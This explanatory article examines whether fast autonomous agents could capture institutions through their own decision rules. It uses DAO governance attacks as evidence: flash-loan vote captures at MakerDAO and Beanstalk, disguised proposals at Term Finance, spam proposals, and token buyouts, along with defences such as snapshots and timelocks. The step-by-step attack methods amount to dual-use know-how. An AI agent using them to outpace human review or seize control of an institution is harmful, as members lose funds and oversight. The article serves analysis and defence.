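# Can fast autonomous agents capture institutions whose decision rules assume slow human participants?

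## What does it mean to capture an institution through its own rules?

Companies, courts, regulators, charities and clubs use procedures to protect themselves. They announce a motion before they vote on it, require a minimum attendance, check who may take part, and often let an officer or committee refuse it. These procedures developed for people, who need days to read a document, talk to allies and get to a meeting. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each step. An agent can read a notice the moment it appears and answer it within a minute.

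Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) have already faced opponents roughly as fast as autonomous agents. DAOs keep their money and rules in programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, and change both by vote. Attackers have repeatedly won these votes and emptied the treasuries, mostly while following the voting rules as written.

Capturing an institution through its own rules means using its decision procedure to gain control of its decisions, against the interests of those it serves. That procedure, or decision rule, turns what participants do (vote, comment, stay silent) into a binding decision. For example, a sailing club might have 200 members and £60,000 in a repair fund. Any member may pin a motion to the noticeboard, and the club votes on it a week later. The motion passes if at least ten members vote yes and they outnumber the noes, and the treasurer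 pays the next morning. About a dozen people usually turn up. One August a newcomer signs up eleven friends, pins up a motion headed "maintenance contract" that pays the whole fund to his own firm, and wins by twelve votes to three without anyone breaking a rule.

If the newcomer had guessed the password to the club's bank account, that would have been a break-in, because the money would have left without any decision by the club. If he had talked the regulars into hiring his firm, and they knew the price, that would have been persuasion. And if the racing members outvote the cruising members and spend the fund on racing sails, the cruisers have lost a contested vote.

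These lines are harder to draw on a blockchain because the rule is itself a program. In 2016 an attacker took about $50 million from The DAO, an early investment fund, by using a bug that let the same withdrawal run repeatedly (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024, *SoK*). No vote took place, so this was a break-in. But some users of Ethereum, the blockchain that hosted the fund, held that "Code is Law" and that the attacker was the rightful owner, according to Dotcom's *Common Vulnerabilities*, an article for the security firm Sigma Prime.

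Deception makes capture harder to distinguish from persuasion. Voters in a DAO mostly read a proposal's description, but the program runs its code, and the two can differ. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared them across more than 10,000 executed proposals and identified 69 as malicious, nine of which the projects concerned have confirmed. Such an attacker can comply with every threshold and waiting period. This is still capture, because the members consented to something other than what the code does.

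The contested win is the hardest case because it depends on whose interests count. In late 2019, DigixDAO, which was set up to build a gold-backed token, held $69 million worth of ether (Ethereum's currency). Its governance tokens, the tradable units that carry voting power in a DAO, were worth only $29 million in total. Traders noticed the gap and pushed to wind up the DAO, and the token holders voted to do so. Feichtinger and colleagues do not call this an attack, because every holder received a proportional share. They would call it one if a majority had kept the treasury for itself. That test is useful but imprecise, because an ordinary payment to a contractor also benefits only some people.

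In 2024, after repeated attempts, a large voter known as Humpy won a grant for an allied group at Compound, a lending service on Ethereum. The grant was 499,000 of Compound's tokens, enough to make the group Compound's largest voting delegate. About 290,000 addresses held the token, and 57 voted. The two sides later struck a compromise and the grant lapsed. Dotcom treats the episode as contentious voting, whereas Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, call it an attack. Low turnout alone is weak evidence of capture, since many routine decisions pass on a handful of votes. This case looks more like capture because the winners were voting themselves lasting power over later votes.

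### The life of a DAO proposal

The article *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* defines DAOs as entities without central leadership that follow decision-making rules encoded in smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. More than 12,000 DAOs manage roughly $28 billion, according to the news site ForkLog (2026).

A DAO's governance tokens resemble company shares, usually with one vote per token. But a company can strip the vote from shares that it holds itself or that an employee has not yet earned, whereas a DAO struggles to tell such holdings apart because its tokens are interchangeable. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs and found that in six of them it had been possible to register such tokens for votes.

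Many large DAOs run some version of the same voting program. OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, the manual for one widely copied version, describes a proposal as a list of coded actions, such as a transfer from the treasury to a named account, plus a description in ordinary language. Only the actions have any effect; the program uses the description just to help compute the proposal's identification number.

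To submit a proposal, an account usually has to control a minimum number of votes, called the proposal threshold. A voting delay then gives members time to notice the proposal and prepare. When the delay ends, the program takes a snapshot of who holds voting power and uses it for the whole vote. Tokens bought later don't count in that vote, and nobody can vote twice by moving tokens to a second account. Members then have a fixed period in which to vote. The result counts only if a minimum amount of voting power, called the quorum, takes part or, in some DAOs, votes yes. An approved proposal usually waits in a timelock, a compulsory pause that lets people who dislike the decision withdraw their money before the program carries it out.

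The exchange Uniswap, one of the largest DAOs, publishes its settings in Uniswap's *Governance Process*. The table sets them beside the nearest human equivalents.

| Step | Uniswap's setting, April 2026 | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal threshold | 1 million UNI (Uniswap's token) | Signatures for a ballot initiative |
| Voting delay | 2 days | Notice of a meeting |
| Snapshot | Taken when the delay ends | Electoral roll, or a company's record date |
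| Voting period | 7 days | Window for postal votes |
| Quorum | 40 million UNI in favour | Minimum attendance |
| Timelock | 2 days | Gap before a new law takes effect |
| Execution | Anyone may trigger it | Officer who signs the payment |

One billion UNI exist, so the threshold is 0.1% of the supply and the quorum is 4%, which OpenZeppelin gives as the common figure. The binding steps take 11 days. Uniswap also asks for at least seven days of forum discussion and a five-day opinion poll beforehand. It describes these as phases that every proposal must complete, but the program enforces only the final phase. Pahari and colleagues point out that a proposer can skip the poll and go straight to the binding vote. Of the 23 days that a proposal takes if it completes every phase, 12 are therefore voluntary.

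A DAO differs most from the sailing club in the last row of the table. The club's treasurer can delay a payment that seems suspicious, but the DAO's program will pay out on any proposal that meets the conditions. However, half of the 48 DAOs sampled by Pahari and colleagues vote in free online polls, after which a small group of trusted people carries out the result or declines to. Two DAOs, Lido and Frax, also use opt-out votes, in which a proposal takes effect unless enough members object in time. Only trusted proposers may start these votes, because an attacker could otherwise wear members down with a stream of harmful proposals, each needing its own objection.

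Few tokens are ever used to vote. Many DAOs require holders to delegate their tokens' votes before the snapshot, either to their own account or to a representative's. According to Uniswap's *Glossary*, holders give up no control by delegating, because the tokens stay in the same wallet and the holder can change the delegate at any time. Most holders still never delegate. Pahari and colleagues found that in 32 of the 36 DAOs that require some such registration, less than half of the eligible tokens had been registered. Tokens not delegated in time cannot be used to vote, so an attacker has to outnumber only the delegated ones.

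Feichtinger and colleagues measured voting participation in 26 DAOs in March 2024. It averaged 34% of delegated tokens where delegation was compulsory, and 5% of all tokens across the sample. Other estimates differ, partly because they count different things. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an average of about 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations, and ForkLog puts turnout at around 20%. Delegation was meant to raise participation by letting busy holders lend their votes to someone who follows the debates, but it also concentrates votes. In three of the 26 DAOs, a single delegate held a majority of the delegated votes.

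### Why study DAOs at all?

Blockchain votes are useful for studying this question partly because their records are more exact than a club's minutes. A blockchain stores every token purchase, on-chain vote and payment with its time, and anyone can read them. Pahari and colleagues could therefore establish that 563,591 of the 682,191 votes for the Compound grant arrived in the last 34 minutes of voting, and that 29 addresses had been gathering tokens over the previous four months. Real money is at stake, so attackers have a reason to try hard. Blockchain votes also involve the difference in speed that the question is about, since the software executes at once while the voters are people who sleep, take holidays and miss messages.

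DAOs are also unusually easy to capture. Their votes are sold on open markets, often to anonymous buyers, whereas nobody can quickly buy the votes of 4% of a town's electorate. Decisions take effect automatically, and an attacker can move the stolen money in seconds. A successful attack on a DAO is therefore weak evidence that the same attack would work on a town council. Successful defences are more informative, because a safeguard that stopped an attacker with these advantages has passed a fairly hard test, provided that it does not depend on something only a blockchain has.

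As far as anyone knows, most of the attackers were people using scripts, which carry out steps a person has already chosen. Their successes show where slow procedures fail, but they don't show that an AI agent can find such weaknesses unaided. Only evidence about agents themselves can settle that question.

### Four kinds of attack

Feichtinger and colleagues gathered 28 real incidents and sorted the methods used into four categories. Their paper's title, *SoK*, is short for systematization of knowledge, a type of survey common in computer security.

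In bribery, the attacker pays token holders for their votes without buying their tokens. In 2021, a proposer at Venus, a lending service, promised supporters $29 million in tokens in return for control of the protocol's finances. The vote passed, but the developers cancelled it.

Token control is simpler. The attacker buys, borrows or already holds enough tokens to win the vote. At Yuan Finance in 2021, 4% of the token supply was enough.

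The human-computer interaction category covers attacks that exploit voters' limited attention or target the websites through which they vote. In 2022, an attacker tried to take over Yam Finance's $3.1 million treasury through a proposal with a bogus description, but the team received a warning and cancelled it. The last category is flaws in code, such as the one at The DAO.

Token control appears in 14 of the 28 incidents, human-computer interaction in nine, code flaws in nine and bribery in four. These add up to more than 28 because eight incidents combined several methods. Nineteen incidents involved no code flaw at all. DAOs rely on paid audits before launch, but almost all the critical problems that those audits had reported were flaws in code. Feichtinger and colleagues caution that they found only a few such reports, though audits that found nothing critical had the same slant. A DAO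 can therefore pass an audit even if anyone could buy control of it for less than its treasury holds.

The survey gathered its 28 incidents from papers, news, social media and conversations with experts. The list is incomplete, and not every incident on it is a capture; a few are probable accidents. Pahari and colleagues labelled 16 of the 28 as governance attacks, reasoning that a different voting mechanism would have prevented them. They say that such attacks work even against bug-free programs, yet by their own count six of the 16 exploited a bug in the voting program. The other ten were token acquisitions, and five of those failed, each time because a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. Their label also leaves out deceptive proposals, which count as capture under the definition given earlier. The number of captures in the survey therefore depends on which of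 these incidents one counts, but it is small in any case.

The problem has grown since. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* reports that in 2026 someone spent $20,200 on tokens of Neutron, a blockchain that was being wound down, and won control of applications holding $9.5 million. Term Finance, another lending service, lost about $8.5 million that August, according to Faridi's *Ethereum Based DeFi Lending Protocol Term Finance Suffers Setback* (2026). In October an attacker won control of Hifi Finance, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*. Feichtinger and colleagues had measured the weaknesses of 26 DAOs, including Hifi, two and a half years earlier. At that time, three Hifi holders each owned more tokens than all members together had delegated.

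### Reaction, volume and persistence

A fast agent has three separate advantages over a human electorate, and different safeguards work against each.

The most obvious advantage of speed is that an agent can act before anyone can respond. In February 2019, attackers used a bug to give themselves voting rights in Genesis Alpha, a small experimental DAO. They then created a proposal, voted for it, passed it and collected about $15,000, all in one transaction. A blockchain carries out all the steps of a transaction together or not at all, so no member could have intervened partway through. The far more costly capture of Beanstalk in 2022 also relied on a vote that left no time to respond.

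Acting fast helps an attacker only if the rules let quick action affect the outcome. On 16 November 2023 an attacker at Indexed Finance, a portfolio manager, bought tokens, made a proposal to seize the treasury, voted for it and sold the tokens, all within ten hours. But the vote was still open, so a founder called for help and members narrowly voted the proposal down. Cancelling it would have been easier. By selling early, the attacker had dropped below the proposal threshold, which allowed anyone to cancel the proposal, but nobody did. A simple monitoring program might have caught this, so fast reactions can help defenders too.

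Volume is the ability to submit more than people can read. An institution's review capacity is the number of submissions its members can read in a given time, and in a dormant DAO it can be close to zero. Synthetify, a trading project, had been inactive for months when an attacker made more than 20 spam proposals over two months of 2023. Each stayed open for seven days, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then submitted one with hidden code that withdrew the funds, about $230,000. Many DAOs now allow each account only one open proposal. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how an attacker can get round this limit by cancelling the proposal once many members have voted, moving the tokens' votes to a fresh account and starting again, until voters tire of paying a fee for every ballot. The sailing club has no such limit, and 400 motions on its noticeboard would hide the one that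 matters.

A persistent attacker can wait, watch and try again with almost no effort. On 9 February 2022, members of Build Finance noticed a takeover proposal, raised the alarm in their chat channel and defeated it. The next day the attacker moved the tokens to another wallet and proposed again. This time nobody noticed, and the attacker took the equivalent of $470,000. Compound's members also defeated two proposals before a third passed, and each proposal drew fewer opposing votes than the one before.

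Waiting can cost an attacker money, because tokens they hold may fall in price and tokens they borrow accrue interest. But waiting takes very little attention from software, while the members of Build Finance had to stay alert every day to keep their treasury.

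## How can a vote be won with borrowed money in a single transaction?

A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower must take out and repay within one blockchain transaction. Because the steps of a transaction take effect together or not at all, the lending program can make repayment a condition of the whole transaction. If the money isn't back by the last step, then as far as the blockchain is concerned the loan never happened and the money never left. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, point out that this removes the risk of default and leaves the lender exposed only to bugs. (DeFi, or decentralized finance, means financial services that run as programs on a blockchain.)

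A lender on a blockchain can't easily sue an anonymous borrower, so ordinary loans require the borrower to pledge assets worth 125% to 150% of the loan. A flash lender needs no pledge and has no reason to care who the borrower is. Anyone who can pay the transaction fee, typically a few dollars, may borrow everything in the pool. By September 2020 the largest pool, at the lending service Aave, held more than $1 billion and charged 0.09%. Most borrowers wanted the money for trading. In July 2020, one of them borrowed about $2 million, swapped it for another currency in one market, swapped it back in a second market, and kept $16,182.

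Using the same loan in a vote gives the borrower voting power without any stake in the result. Votes go with tokens partly on the theory that large holders will be careful, because a bad decision lowers the price of their tokens. A flash borrower returns the tokens before anyone else can trade, and so loses nothing if their price falls. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* notes that a program that checks only how many votes an account has right now cannot distinguish a long-standing holder from somebody renting capital for thirty seconds.

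Two thefts in February 2020 used flash loans to manipulate prices. Within weeks, OpenZeppelin (2020) predicted that flash loans would next be used to manipulate votes. It observed that many DAOs assumed nobody outside the founding team held a very large number of tokens. Qin and colleagues found that the attackers in the two thefts, who made about $350,000 and $600,000, had chosen their amounts badly. An optimisation program took less than 13 milliseconds to find amounts that would have earned $829,500 and $1.1 million, though people had devised the plans it was optimising.

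### MakerDAO's missing delay

MakerDAO issues DAI, a currency meant to stay worth one dollar, as loans against deposits of ether and other assets. In early 2020 it was the largest DeFi project. Holders of its governance token, MKR, voted continuously by locking tokens behind a program called the executive contract, which controlled the deposits. A rival contract took over as soon as it had more tokens behind it. The system had a timelock, but MakerDAO had set it to zero.

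In December 2019 a freelance developer, Micah Zoltu, published a warning titled "How to turn $20M into $340M in 15 seconds". It said that anyone with about $20 million worth of MKR could vote in a contract that sent them all the ether in MakerDAO, and that defenders would have "0 seconds" to respond, as quoted in The Next Web's *Dev says MakerDAO attackers could turn $20M in Ethereum into $340M* (2019). Wouter Kampmann, head of engineering at the Maker Foundation, said the community had discussed the matter in detail and preferred no delay for now, according to CoinDesk's *Developer Flags Big-Money Loophole for Stealing All the ETH in MakerDAO*.

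MakerDAO then held a binding vote on a 24-hour delay, and the proposal narrowly failed. In The Block's *MakerDAO stakeholders vote down security proposal to address ETH collateral risk* (2020), Mariano Conti, MakerDAO's head of smart contracts, said the likely reasons were that the vote fell close to the holidays and that some holders had been persuaded by the argument for no delay. The system had launched only in November, its engineers thought a bug was much more likely than a hostile vote, and a 24-hour delay would also have delayed any bug fix. The argument was reasonable, but it depended on a hostile vote staying expensive.

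In *The Decentralized Financial Crisis*, Gudgeon, Perez and colleagues (2020) calculated how cheaply an attacker could win a MakerDAO vote. On 7 February 2020, the incumbent contract had 76,000 MKR behind it. But whenever holders were moving their votes to a new contract, the old and new contracts were briefly almost level, and 50,000 MKR, worth $27.5 million, could then outvote either one. Winning would give the attacker control of ether worth about $470 million. An attacker buying 1,000 MKR a day would have had enough in under two months, though MakerDAO's team seemed to know its large holders and might have noticed a new one.

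With a flash loan, the attack needed only two transactions. The first would place a malicious contract on the blockchain. The second would borrow ether, exchange it for 50,000 MKR, vote the malicious contract into power, take the deposits and use them to repay the loan. At the going price, 50,000 MKR cost 114,746 ether, but so large a purchase would have raised the total to 378,940. The two main flash lenders held only about 97,000 ether between them, too little for the attack. Aave's pool was growing by 5.18% a day, and at that rate it alone would have held enough in 66 days. Gudgeon and colleagues estimated a net profit of $191 million for about $15 in fees, and the attacker could have written the transaction to cancel itself if it was unprofitable.

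The researchers told MakerDAO about the flash-loan version of the attack on 18 February, and three days later MakerDAO introduced a 24-hour delay. The delay blocked this version because the attacker would have needed the stolen ether to repay the loan in the same transaction and would have received it a day too late.

The delay did not stop anyone from winning a vote with borrowed tokens. On 23 October 2020 B.Protocol, a start-up whose service ran on top of MakerDAO, submitted a proposal asking for access to MakerDAO's price data. CoinDesk and The Block's *MakerDAO issues warning after a flash loan is used* describe how, three days later, B.Protocol took a flash loan of ether, used the ether as collateral to borrow 13,000 MKR (worth about $7 million), passed its own proposal with those tokens and returned everything. Because it had borrowed the MKR instead of buying it, it could repay with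 the same tokens and did not need to take anything from MakerDAO's deposits. A timelock of any length would still have let those votes count and would only have given others time to react to the result.

Yaron Velner, B.Protocol's founder, said the proposal would probably have passed anyway. In a thread on MakerDAO's forum, *[Urgent] Flash Loans and securing the Maker Protocol*, he wrote that he had wanted to start a technical discussion and that he regretted not reporting the weakness more responsibly.

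MakerDAO first responded with an emergency package, set out in its *Executive Vote* (2020). The package lengthened the delay, which had by then fallen to 12 hours, to 72 hours. It also removed two emergency switches that let voters immediately freeze the price data or halt forced sales of borrowers' collateral. This kept anyone with borrowed votes from using the switches, but it also meant that MakerDAO's own members would have to wait three days to act in a real emergency.

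The lasting remedy was a new voting program, which MakerDAO proposed to members that December in *Maker DsChief 1.2 Governance Security Update Requires MKR Holder Actions* (2020). Tokens locked for a vote could be unlocked only in a later block, which is a batch of transactions recorded on a blockchain. This rule made it safe for MakerDAO to restore its emergency switches. During the changeover, a small holder might have seized the new program while few tokens were locked in it, so it stayed inactive until 80,000 MKR supported it. Until then, nobody could decide anything.

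### The capture of Beanstalk

Sixteen months later, Beanstalk still had no such protection. It too issued a currency, the Bean, meant to be worth a dollar. People who deposited Beans and certain related assets received Stalk, which gave them voting power.

On 12 February 2022, a member called Mr Mochi wrote in Beanstalk's chat that the rules did not seem to account for flash-loan attacks on governance, and asked whether there would be an emergency committee to block them. The developers, known jointly as Publius, replied that such manipulation was "not a concern in any capacity" until people could trade Stalk. But an attacker didn't need to buy Stalk, because depositing borrowed assets produced it immediately. In a public question session on 12 April, somebody asked why Beanstalk wasn't susceptible to flash-loan attacks, and the developer who replied talked only about price manipulation.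 The attack came five days later. The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million* reported both exchanges.

Beanstalk had two ways to carry out a proposal. The ordinary route was available only after voting had closed. A flash loan could not have exploited it, according to *Hack Analysis*, an article by gmhacker.eth for the bug-bounty company Immunefi. The emergency route was available from one day after a proposal was filed, while voting was still open, and required two-thirds of the voting power. It let someone vote for a proposal and execute it in the same transaction.

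On 16 April the attacker bought and deposited enough Beans to qualify as a proposer. The reconstruction by gmhacker.eth uses about 70 ether for this, then worth a little over $210,000. The attacker then filed two proposals, one to transfer Beanstalk's deposits to the attacker and one to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the attacker disguised the first as a donation too, and that the developers noticed it during the 24-hour wait. They thought it "very strange" but did not realise an attack was under way.

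The next day the attacker ran a single transaction. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* traces the steps:

1. The attacker took flash loans of about $1.04 billion in five currencies, $1 billion of it from Aave.
2. They converted the money into assets that Beanstalk accepted as deposits, deposited them, and so held more than 78% of the votes.
3. They called the emergency function. The program confirmed that a day had passed and that the votes exceeded two-thirds, and carried out the proposal.
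4. The proposal sent them Beanstalk's deposits, including the ones they had just made. They converted these back and repaid the loans, with $900,000 in interest to Aave.
5. They kept 24,830 ether, worth about $76 million, and sent $250,000 to Ukraine's donation address.

All this took less than 13 seconds. Accounts of the theft usually put the loss at $182 million (e.g. Morris, 2022, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*). This exceeds the attacker's gain largely because it values Beans at a dollar each, and their price fell by about 90% after the news broke. Beanstalk's team offered a $1.8 million bounty for the return of 90% of the funds. It also scrapped the voting program and moved control to a wallet that requires signatures from several community members.

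The attack was a capture rather than a break-in because the raider "completely obeyed the project's rules", as the cryptocurrency critic David Gerard wrote. In a summary quoted by The Paypers, Beanstalk's developers blamed their program's lack of a measure of voting share that could resist a flash loan. Beanstalk had paid Omniscia for an audit, but Omniscia said the code in use differed from the code it had examined. The developers disputed Omniscia's account.

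The attack didn't require anyone to think quickly. The attacker could take their time preparing the transaction, and the developers had a full day's notice of the proposal. The notice was of little use because the attacker's votes did not exist yet. A member who checked the tally an hour before the end would have seen a strange proposal with hardly any support.

### Why one block is enough

A flash loan must be repaid within the transaction that issues it, and each transaction belongs to a single block, so any rule that makes voters hold tokens from one block into the next excludes flash loans. MakerDAO's new program did this by keeping the tokens in place after the vote. The borrower cannot return them in time, so the repayment fails and the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the vote. A developer working on the fix wrote in the forum thread that "even just a single block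 delay" would be sufficient. On Ethereum that delay lasts only seconds, so it barely affects honest voters.

A snapshot of token balances taken before voting opens also prevents someone from voting with flash-loaned tokens, because the program counts balances from an earlier block, when the borrower held no tokens.

The snapshot of token holdings has to come from a block that is already complete. FutureSwapX, a trading project, lost about $500,000 on 14 December 2025 because its program took the snapshot at the moment somebody created a proposal. According to Verichains' *Governance Attack*, the attacker took a flash loan of 3.6 million tokens and created a proposal while holding them, so the program recorded the attacker as their owner for that vote. The attacker then voted with the full amount and returned the tokens, all in one transaction. Verichains recommends taking the snapshot from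 the block before the proposal.

### Votes that are bought or borrowed for longer

A snapshot shows only that an account held tokens at one moment. Someone who buys tokens before that moment can sell them right after it and still vote.

Ordinary borrowing remains possible, and the borrower can have almost as little interest in the DAO's success as a flash borrower. Someone who borrows 1,000 tokens owes 1,000 tokens, whatever they are worth, so a fall in the price doesn't hurt them. The borrower's costs are the interest and the collateral. Several people in the MakerDAO thread wanted to raise these costs by locking voters' tokens for a day, a week or longer. One of the developers replied that nobody knew how long the lock would have to be, and that holders might stop voting if it tied up their tokens. MakerDAO dealt with flash loans first and left the rest for later.

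Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, propose replacing the single snapshot with a series of them. The program records every account's balance at each block, and the DAO assigns each of these snapshots a weight. An account's voting power is the sum of its past balances, each multiplied by the weight for that snapshot:

voting power = w₁ × balance₁ + w₂ × balance₂ + … + wₘ × balanceₘ

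One of their examples uses five snapshots, weighted 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 from oldest to newest. A member who had held 100 tokens throughout would have 120 votes, while a newcomer who bought 1,000 tokens just before the last snapshot would have 100. An attacker would have to buy far more tokens or hold them for longer to outvote established members, and either would make the attack more expensive.

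The idea is sensible but almost untested. Wango and colleagues only reasoned about how the scheme would have fared in past cases, without running a simulation or a trial in a working DAO. One of these cases, the theft from a payments project called UPCX, involved a compromised administrator's account and no vote. They also say that Beanstalk's voting used snapshots, but the code that gmhacker.eth reproduces counted votes as they stood at that instant. They say that the newest snapshot in their example counts for 10%, but the weights add up to 1.2, so it counts for about 8%. A larger problem is that they let the community or a central party set the weights, and suggest putting more weight on recent balances when a DAO wants to encourage trading. An attacker who won one vote could then change the weights to make the next one easier to win.

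Curve, an exchange for dollar-pegged currencies, has used a related system. Its members lock their tokens for up to four years and receive votes in proportion to the amount and length of the lock. Those votes shrink as the lock runs down. Wango and colleagues say there is no record of a successful flash-loan attack on Curve's governance. Unlike a weighted history of past balances, the lock keeps voters exposed to the consequences of their decision. But many people don't want to lock up their savings for years, so control may end up with the few who are willing to.

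Some DAOs still lack the simple protections. Between 9 June and 6 August 2026, attackers captured at least seven blockchain projects, with combined losses of about $22 million, according to *Governance Takeovers* by Blockaid, which sells a tool for screening governance proposals. At one of the seven, Unicly, the attacker flash-borrowed the votes for a single block. MakerDAO had worked out how to prevent this six years earlier.

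The first of the seven was Token of Power, or TOP, a small Ethereum project for settling trades. On 9 June an attacker withdrew about 664 ether from Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where money came from, and bought just over half of TOP's 16,384 tokens. TOP had no timelock, so the attacker could create a proposal, vote for it and execute it in one transaction. TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover* describes this as the governance design "working as written". The proposal created 10 billion new tokens for the attacker, who sold them into a trading pool for 944.2 ether, or about $1.59 million.

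TRM Labs values the original 664 ether at $2.7 million, which would mean that the attacker lost money. At the price implied by Blockaid's figures, the ether was worth about $1.1 million, so the attacker made a profit of roughly $470,000 even if all of it was spent on tokens.

TOP ran on an early version of Aragon, a toolkit for building DAOs. AMBCrypto's *Governance takeover lets attacker mint 10B TOP tokens in $1.5m exploit* notes that many DAOs adopted such software in Ethereum's earlier years and that some of it is still running. A snapshot would not have saved TOP, because the attacker actually owned the tokens. A timelock would have helped by giving people with ether in the trading pool time to withdraw it, though members still could not have defeated the proposal, because they could no longer outvote the attacker.

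## Why do attacks succeed when the rules impose a delay?

TOP's investors had no warning, but members of Term Finance, BonkDAO, Indexed Finance and Tornado Cash had a chance to object before a hostile proposal took effect. Three of these four DAOs still lost control, each because the delay failed for a different reason. Indexed Finance escaped partly through luck.

### Term Finance's unused veto

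Term Finance is a lending service on Ethereum. Besides its lending markets, it offered vaults, which pool depositors' money and lend it out. Depositors receive shares in a vault, and an outside firm called a curator chooses where the money goes. When a curator wanted to change a vault's settings, the change waited in a queue for seven days, then took effect unless depositors had voted to veto it. Sawinyh (2026), in *Term Finance*, explains that a vault might use an opt-out vote like this because curators change settings constantly and hardly any depositors vote, so requiring a quorum would freeze the vault.

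Few depositors were eligible to vote because almost none had exchanged their shares for a separate voting token, a step called wrapping. Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover*, a report from a company that sells cover against such losses, found that nobody voted in five veto votes between August 2025 and June 2026. In the main vault for ether, only one account was eligible to vote, and it held 0.05 wrapped shares.

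On 17 August 2026 someone deposited 0.5 ether (about $1,000) in that vault, wrapped the shares and filed a proposal, all within a few minutes. The proposal had the curator's usual title and text, including the line "Vote YES to VETO the curator's proposed vault parameter changes". But the first of its 17 coded actions set the seven-day timelock to zero, later ones called in the money that the vault had lent out and sent it to the attacker, and none vetoed anything. A depositor who followed the text and voted yes would have been voting to approve the theft.

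The vote stayed open for six days, and only the attacker voted. It closed at 06:25:35 on 23 August, and twelve seconds later the attacker executed the proposal and took 2,841.74 ether. A second wallet then took $1.68 million from five more vaults, which held a dollar-pegged currency. Nexus Mutual puts the attacker's stake in each of those vaults at $5. The attacker did not disguise these proposals, whose titles were just three dots. The total loss was about $8.5 million.

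The attacker held a majority of the shares that counted in the vote, though accounts of the theft disagree about this. BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) examined the voting program and found that a proposal needed more yes votes than noes, plus a minimum turnout. The program counted only wrapped shares, and the attacker held 0.485 of the 0.535 that existed, or 90.66%. The proposal would have failed without the attacker's own vote. Sawinyh, writing about four hours after the first withdrawal, calculated that the attacker owned 0.017% of the ether vault's shares and concluded that the attacker only needed other holders to stay silent. His percentage is correct, but it is a share of the whole vault, including shares that were not wrapped and so did not count.

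Term Labs, the company behind the service, has not published a full post-mortem that settles the matter. OneKey's *Term Labs Says Affected Vault Fixed-Rate Lending Positions Have Been Restored* (2026) summarises the company's analysis, which confirms that the proposals cut the delays to zero. Rekt's *Term Labs* criticises the company's early updates for disclosing less than outside researchers had already worked out from the blockchain.

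According to *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (Anmol, 2026), the minimum turnout was 5%. The program counted wrapped shares only, so the minimum came to 0.027 of a share, worth less than $100. If it had counted all 2,838 shares in the vault, the minimum would have been about 142 shares, worth around $300,000. That would have deterred some attackers, but anyone who could raise the money would have got it back, and taken everyone else's, when they emptied the vault.

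One depositor held over 99.9% of the ether vault, so its empty vote doesn't fit the usual explanation that thousands of small holders each leave voting to somebody else. Nexus Mutual reports that this depositor wrapped their 2,837 shares more than an hour after the money had gone. If they had wrapped them before 17 August, they could have outvoted the attacker by nearly 6,000 to one.

Wrapping shares during the six days of voting would have been too late because, according to BlockSec, the program took its snapshot when the attacker created the proposal and did not count shares wrapped afterwards. Uniswap gives members two days between the proposal and the snapshot to get their votes ready. Term's depositors had no such interval, so even an alert depositor could do no more than withdraw during the six days. Late wrapping can still block an attacker's next proposal, though, and Nexus Mutual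 credits it with saving two other vaults.

The seven-day timelock should have given everyone a second chance to leave, but it failed because the proposal could change the timelock itself. The depositors' vote probably needed some authority over the timelock, since a veto has to remove something from the queue, but it evidently had enough to abolish the wait. The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026), as updated in October, still had no explanation from the company of why the timelock and the veto failed.

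BlockSec also faults Term for having no guardian, meaning a person or committee that could cancel the proposal during the wait. After the theft, Term Labs removed the DAOs' powers over the vaults, so it may have been able to intervene earlier if anyone there had noticed.

### Votes that pass by default

Other vaults use opt-out votes much like Term's. At Exponent, another vault service, a manager proposes a change, depositors may vote to reject it, and a timelock follows, according to its documentation. *Guardian Setup for LlamaRisk crvUSD Vault*, a post on the lending service Morpho's forum, describes a veto for which depositors must also wrap their shares. Zellic's *Vote aggregation* (2025), part of an audit of Circuit DAO, warned that large holders might push proposals through if members had no time to organise a veto. Term's depositors had plenty of time between votes but were not organised.

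An opt-out vote is reasonable when only trusted people can start one, which is how Lido and Frax use it. According to Anmol, Term required no voting power to make a proposal. The ether vault's first four proposals came from the curator's account, but the fifth came from a program created six minutes earlier and was subject to the same voting rules.

The opt-out rule helped create the conditions for the attacker's proposal to pass, although silence alone did not pass it. Depositors had no reason to wrap their shares unless they wanted to object, and they had got used to ignoring the curator's notices because nothing bad happened when they did. An attacker could see from the public blockchain that nobody had taken part for a year, and could work out how much a majority would cost before spending anything.

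Under an opt-out rule, a proposal that everyone ignores passes, whereas it would fail in an ordinary vote with a quorum. Members therefore have to read every notice. Suppose the sailing club decided that any motion passes unless ten members object within a week. The newcomer who wanted the repair fund would no longer need eleven friends, only a week in August when fewer than ten members looked at the noticeboard.

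### BonkDAO's six-day vote

BonkDAO managed a treasury of BONK, a joke currency on the Solana blockchain. It did require yes votes equal to 1% of the token supply for a proposal to pass. On 30 June 2026 an anonymous account submitted a proposal titled "Sowellian BonkDAO", which promised to reform the organisation. It also contained an instruction to transfer 4.43 trillion BONK, worth about $20 million, to an account the proposer controlled. The instruction was visible from the first day, according to QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026).

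On 4 and 5 July a second account bought and borrowed BONK until it held about 882 billion, slightly more than the 880 billion needed. It voted on 6 July, shortly before the deadline. The final count was 882.4 billion in favour and 0.7 billion against. BonkDAO had set its timelock to zero, so the program paid out in the same transaction that closed the vote.

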